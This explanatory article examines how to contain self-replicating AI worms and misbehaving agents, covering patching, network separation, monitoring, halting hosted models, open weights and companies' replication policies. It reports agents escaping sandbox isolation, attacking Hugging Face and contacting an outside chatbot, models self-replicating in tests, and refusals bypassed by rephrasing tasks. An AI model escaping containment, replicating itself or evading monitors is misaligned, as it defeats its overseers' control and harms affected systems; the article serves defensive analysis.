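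Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so it is a poor guide to how fast maintainers are patching. It had gained only 15 fixes since early September, a pace at which clearing the backlog would take almost fifty years. By the end of November, the company had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That was nearly three times as many as four weeks earlier, but seven out of eight flaws still had no confirmed patch. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. It omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

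The main bottleneck is human attention. In October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the roughly 29,000 possible flaws on Anthropic's list. Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had looked into by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

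Patching does less against an agent that misbehaves inside its operator's own systems, because the operator has usually given the agent much of its access. The operator can close any gap it discovers, but two days after OpenAI closed one in July, its agents were using another.

### The case that AI helps defenders

An AI that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who have some advantages. Defenders can look for flaws before releasing the software, they often have access to code that outsiders can't see, and one fix can protect every user who installs it.

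AI tools for finding vulnerabilities have become much better. On the CyberGym test, language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which announces free regular scans for open-source projects. Mozilla used AI agents to find 271 unknown flaws in Firefox in a single run, according to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

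Both companies own the systems they were working on and have staff to repair them. A volunteer who maintains a small project can't handle reports at that rate, although AI may also take over some of the checking. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses on a company's own network, and call for automated ways to verify patches.

Garrity doubts the danger as well as the benefits. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he credits to Anthropic. That may mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that the maintainers patched them in time.

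AI will probably help defenders most where a well-staffed company sends out updates automatically, as browser makers do. It will do little for a cheap TV box whose manufacturer never issues updates, however many flaws AI finds in it.

### Separating networks

A company can divide its network so that the computers in its accounts department cannot contact the ones that run its factory. If it divides 1,000 computers into 20 sections of 50, a worm that cannot cross between sections will infect at most 50.

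Dividing a network into sections holds up better than patching against an AI worm, because it doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the worm will use. Guan and colleagues ran their prototype on what they call a worst case, a network where every machine could contact every other. They think even basic separation would have limited the worm substantially, but they did not test this. Real companies allow some traffic between sections, and an adaptive worm could look for those connections, but defenders would have fewer connections to watch than on an undivided network.

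OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems since July, when its agents used a shared store of software packages to get around their isolation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what each job can do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and an outer boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. SecurityWeek reports that taking over one job should no longer be enough for an agent to reach the internet or OpenAI's internal networks. OpenAI also tests the barriers by having its strongest models keep trying to break out.

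Even so, on 20 September an agent working on a search task used a misconfigured service to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more independent barriers.

Separation becomes less practical when a company puts a model to work, because an agent needs some access to do its job, whereas a worm can be locked out of a network completely with no loss to anyone. OpenAI's employees use new models before the public does, and at that stage a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk, and says it then relies more on monitoring and on how well the model has been trained to behave.

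### Detecting unusual behaviour

Security software detects an ordinary worm by its code or the traffic it produces. Every copy of Slammer sent the same packet, so administrators could block it with one rule once they had seen it.

An AI worm may do something different on each machine, which makes a single rule less useful. But the Toronto prototype left recognisable traces, including the same login details used on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm built to hide might not leave such traces. The prototype was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network. That gives defenders more time, although faster chips and more efficient models will shorten that time.

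Automated detection matters more if the worm copies itself as fast as the agents in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues put the time per copy at 30 to 60 minutes, which they consider too fast for a team that investigates each intrusion by hand.

An AI company can watch its own agents far more closely than a network administrator can watch a worm. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI monitors all the reasoning its most advanced models produce in research and whenever employees use them with tools. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't, so OpenAI also tests how easy each model is to monitor. According to SecurityWeek, another check inspects the model's internal activity at every token.

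In September, the monitors flagged the agent's messages to the outside chatbot within 15 minutes. A person began looking at the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. This was much faster than in July, when the company took nine days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but people still accounted for most of the delay.

### Seizing command servers

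Many kinds of malware receive commands from a server that their owner controls. If the police seize the server, or defenders take over its address, the infected machines stay infected but receive no new commands. The working group contained Conficker this way. The method would have been useless against Slammer or the Morris worm, which needed no commands.

An AI worm's closest equivalent to a command server is the machine that runs its model. If a company provides the model, the company can close the worm's account. The Toronto prototype instead ran copies of its model on several captured machines, so defenders could not stop it by taking any one of them offline. They could still slow it by disconnecting a few machines with the expensive chips needed to run the model, because the other machines depended on them. Disconnecting the same number of ordinary machines would slow it less.

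Cutting a worm off from its authors would also achieve less if the worm could plan for itself. Computers still infected with Conficker do little harm because they receive no orders. An AI worm cut off in the same way could keep looking for new ways into other machines as long as it had chips to run on.

When agents misbehave inside the company that runs them, nobody has to seize anything. The company already controls the servers on which they run.

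### Halting a hosted model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now contains its models, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system it uses to stop them. When someone orders a job halted, the model's output for it stops within 35 seconds. The halt takes effect on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researchers who wrote the job's software included no way to stop it. Model output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

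A halt within 35 seconds would have stopped the agents in Palisade's chain when they were about 1% of the way through making their next copy. The Slammer worm, at its early rate, would have grown about seventeenfold in that time.

But the 35 seconds start only when somebody orders the halt. In September the human review took about 250 times as long as the halt is supposed to take, so a faster halt would have made almost no difference. A halt also can't return stolen data or stop ordinary programs that an agent has already started on someone else's computer.

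### Open weights and scarce chips

Nobody can halt an open-weight model in this way. The developer can take down the original files and ask hosting sites to do the same, which makes new copies harder to get, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them. The developer also cannot rely on the model's refusals. Air and colleagues found that Qwen models often refused to break into a server but did so when the researchers described the task differently.

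A developer therefore has much more influence before it publishes the weights than afterwards. For instance, it can give software companies early access, an option Halstead and Righetti asked about in their survey.

Defenders may still be able to find the hardware, because a large model needs data-centre chips, which few companies make and which use a lot of electricity. Air and colleagues give rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the single chip that ran their smaller models and $5 to $8 an hour for the pair that ran the largest. A thief who used the pair day and night would take computing worth $120 to $192 a day. That gives owners a good reason to check what their machines are running, and there are far fewer of them than owners of home computers.

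This advantage shrinks as the models that fit on consumer graphics cards improve. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once self-replication works on such cards. Finding the copies would then be more like finding Conficker, a search that national clean-up campaigns did not visibly speed up.

### What the companies' rules say about replication

AI companies could also try to prevent replication by requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can copy itself. Anthropic and OpenAI once planned to do this, but both have since loosened their rules.

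Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Air and colleagues report that the policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for "ASL-3", a set of stronger protections against theft and misuse. In 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a "tracked" category to a "research" category, so the ability to replicate no longer delays a release.

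Anthropic argued in 2024 that this degree of autonomy did not by itself call for ASL-3. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more closely and prepare stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* limits its tracked categories to risks that meet several criteria, including being plausible, measurable and severe, and OpenAI judged that replication did not yet meet them all. Whether a category is tracked matters because OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

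Live in the Future objects that the companies relaxed their rules in "near-perfect lockstep" with the rise in replication success from 6% to 81%. It also criticises Anthropic for giving up a binding commitment to halt development if its safety measures fell behind. The timing fits less well than the article suggests, because Anthropic's 2024 change and OpenAI's change both came before the release of Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6%. Only Anthropic's final step, in February 2026, falls within the period of rapid improvement.

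Palisade's results support a better version of the criticism. OpenAI still tracks hacking ability, but that may not catch a model that becomes able to spread by itself. The Claude models in Palisade's tests were almost perfect at breaking in from the start but got better at installing a working copy, and a test of hacking alone would have missed that improvement.

A rule about Anthropic's own models would not restrain a worm built on another developer's open weights. An agent can also cause trouble inside the company that runs it without replicating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to addressing that danger, because it covers some internal uses in which a model might get around oversight. OpenAI issued the framework in May 2026, two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.
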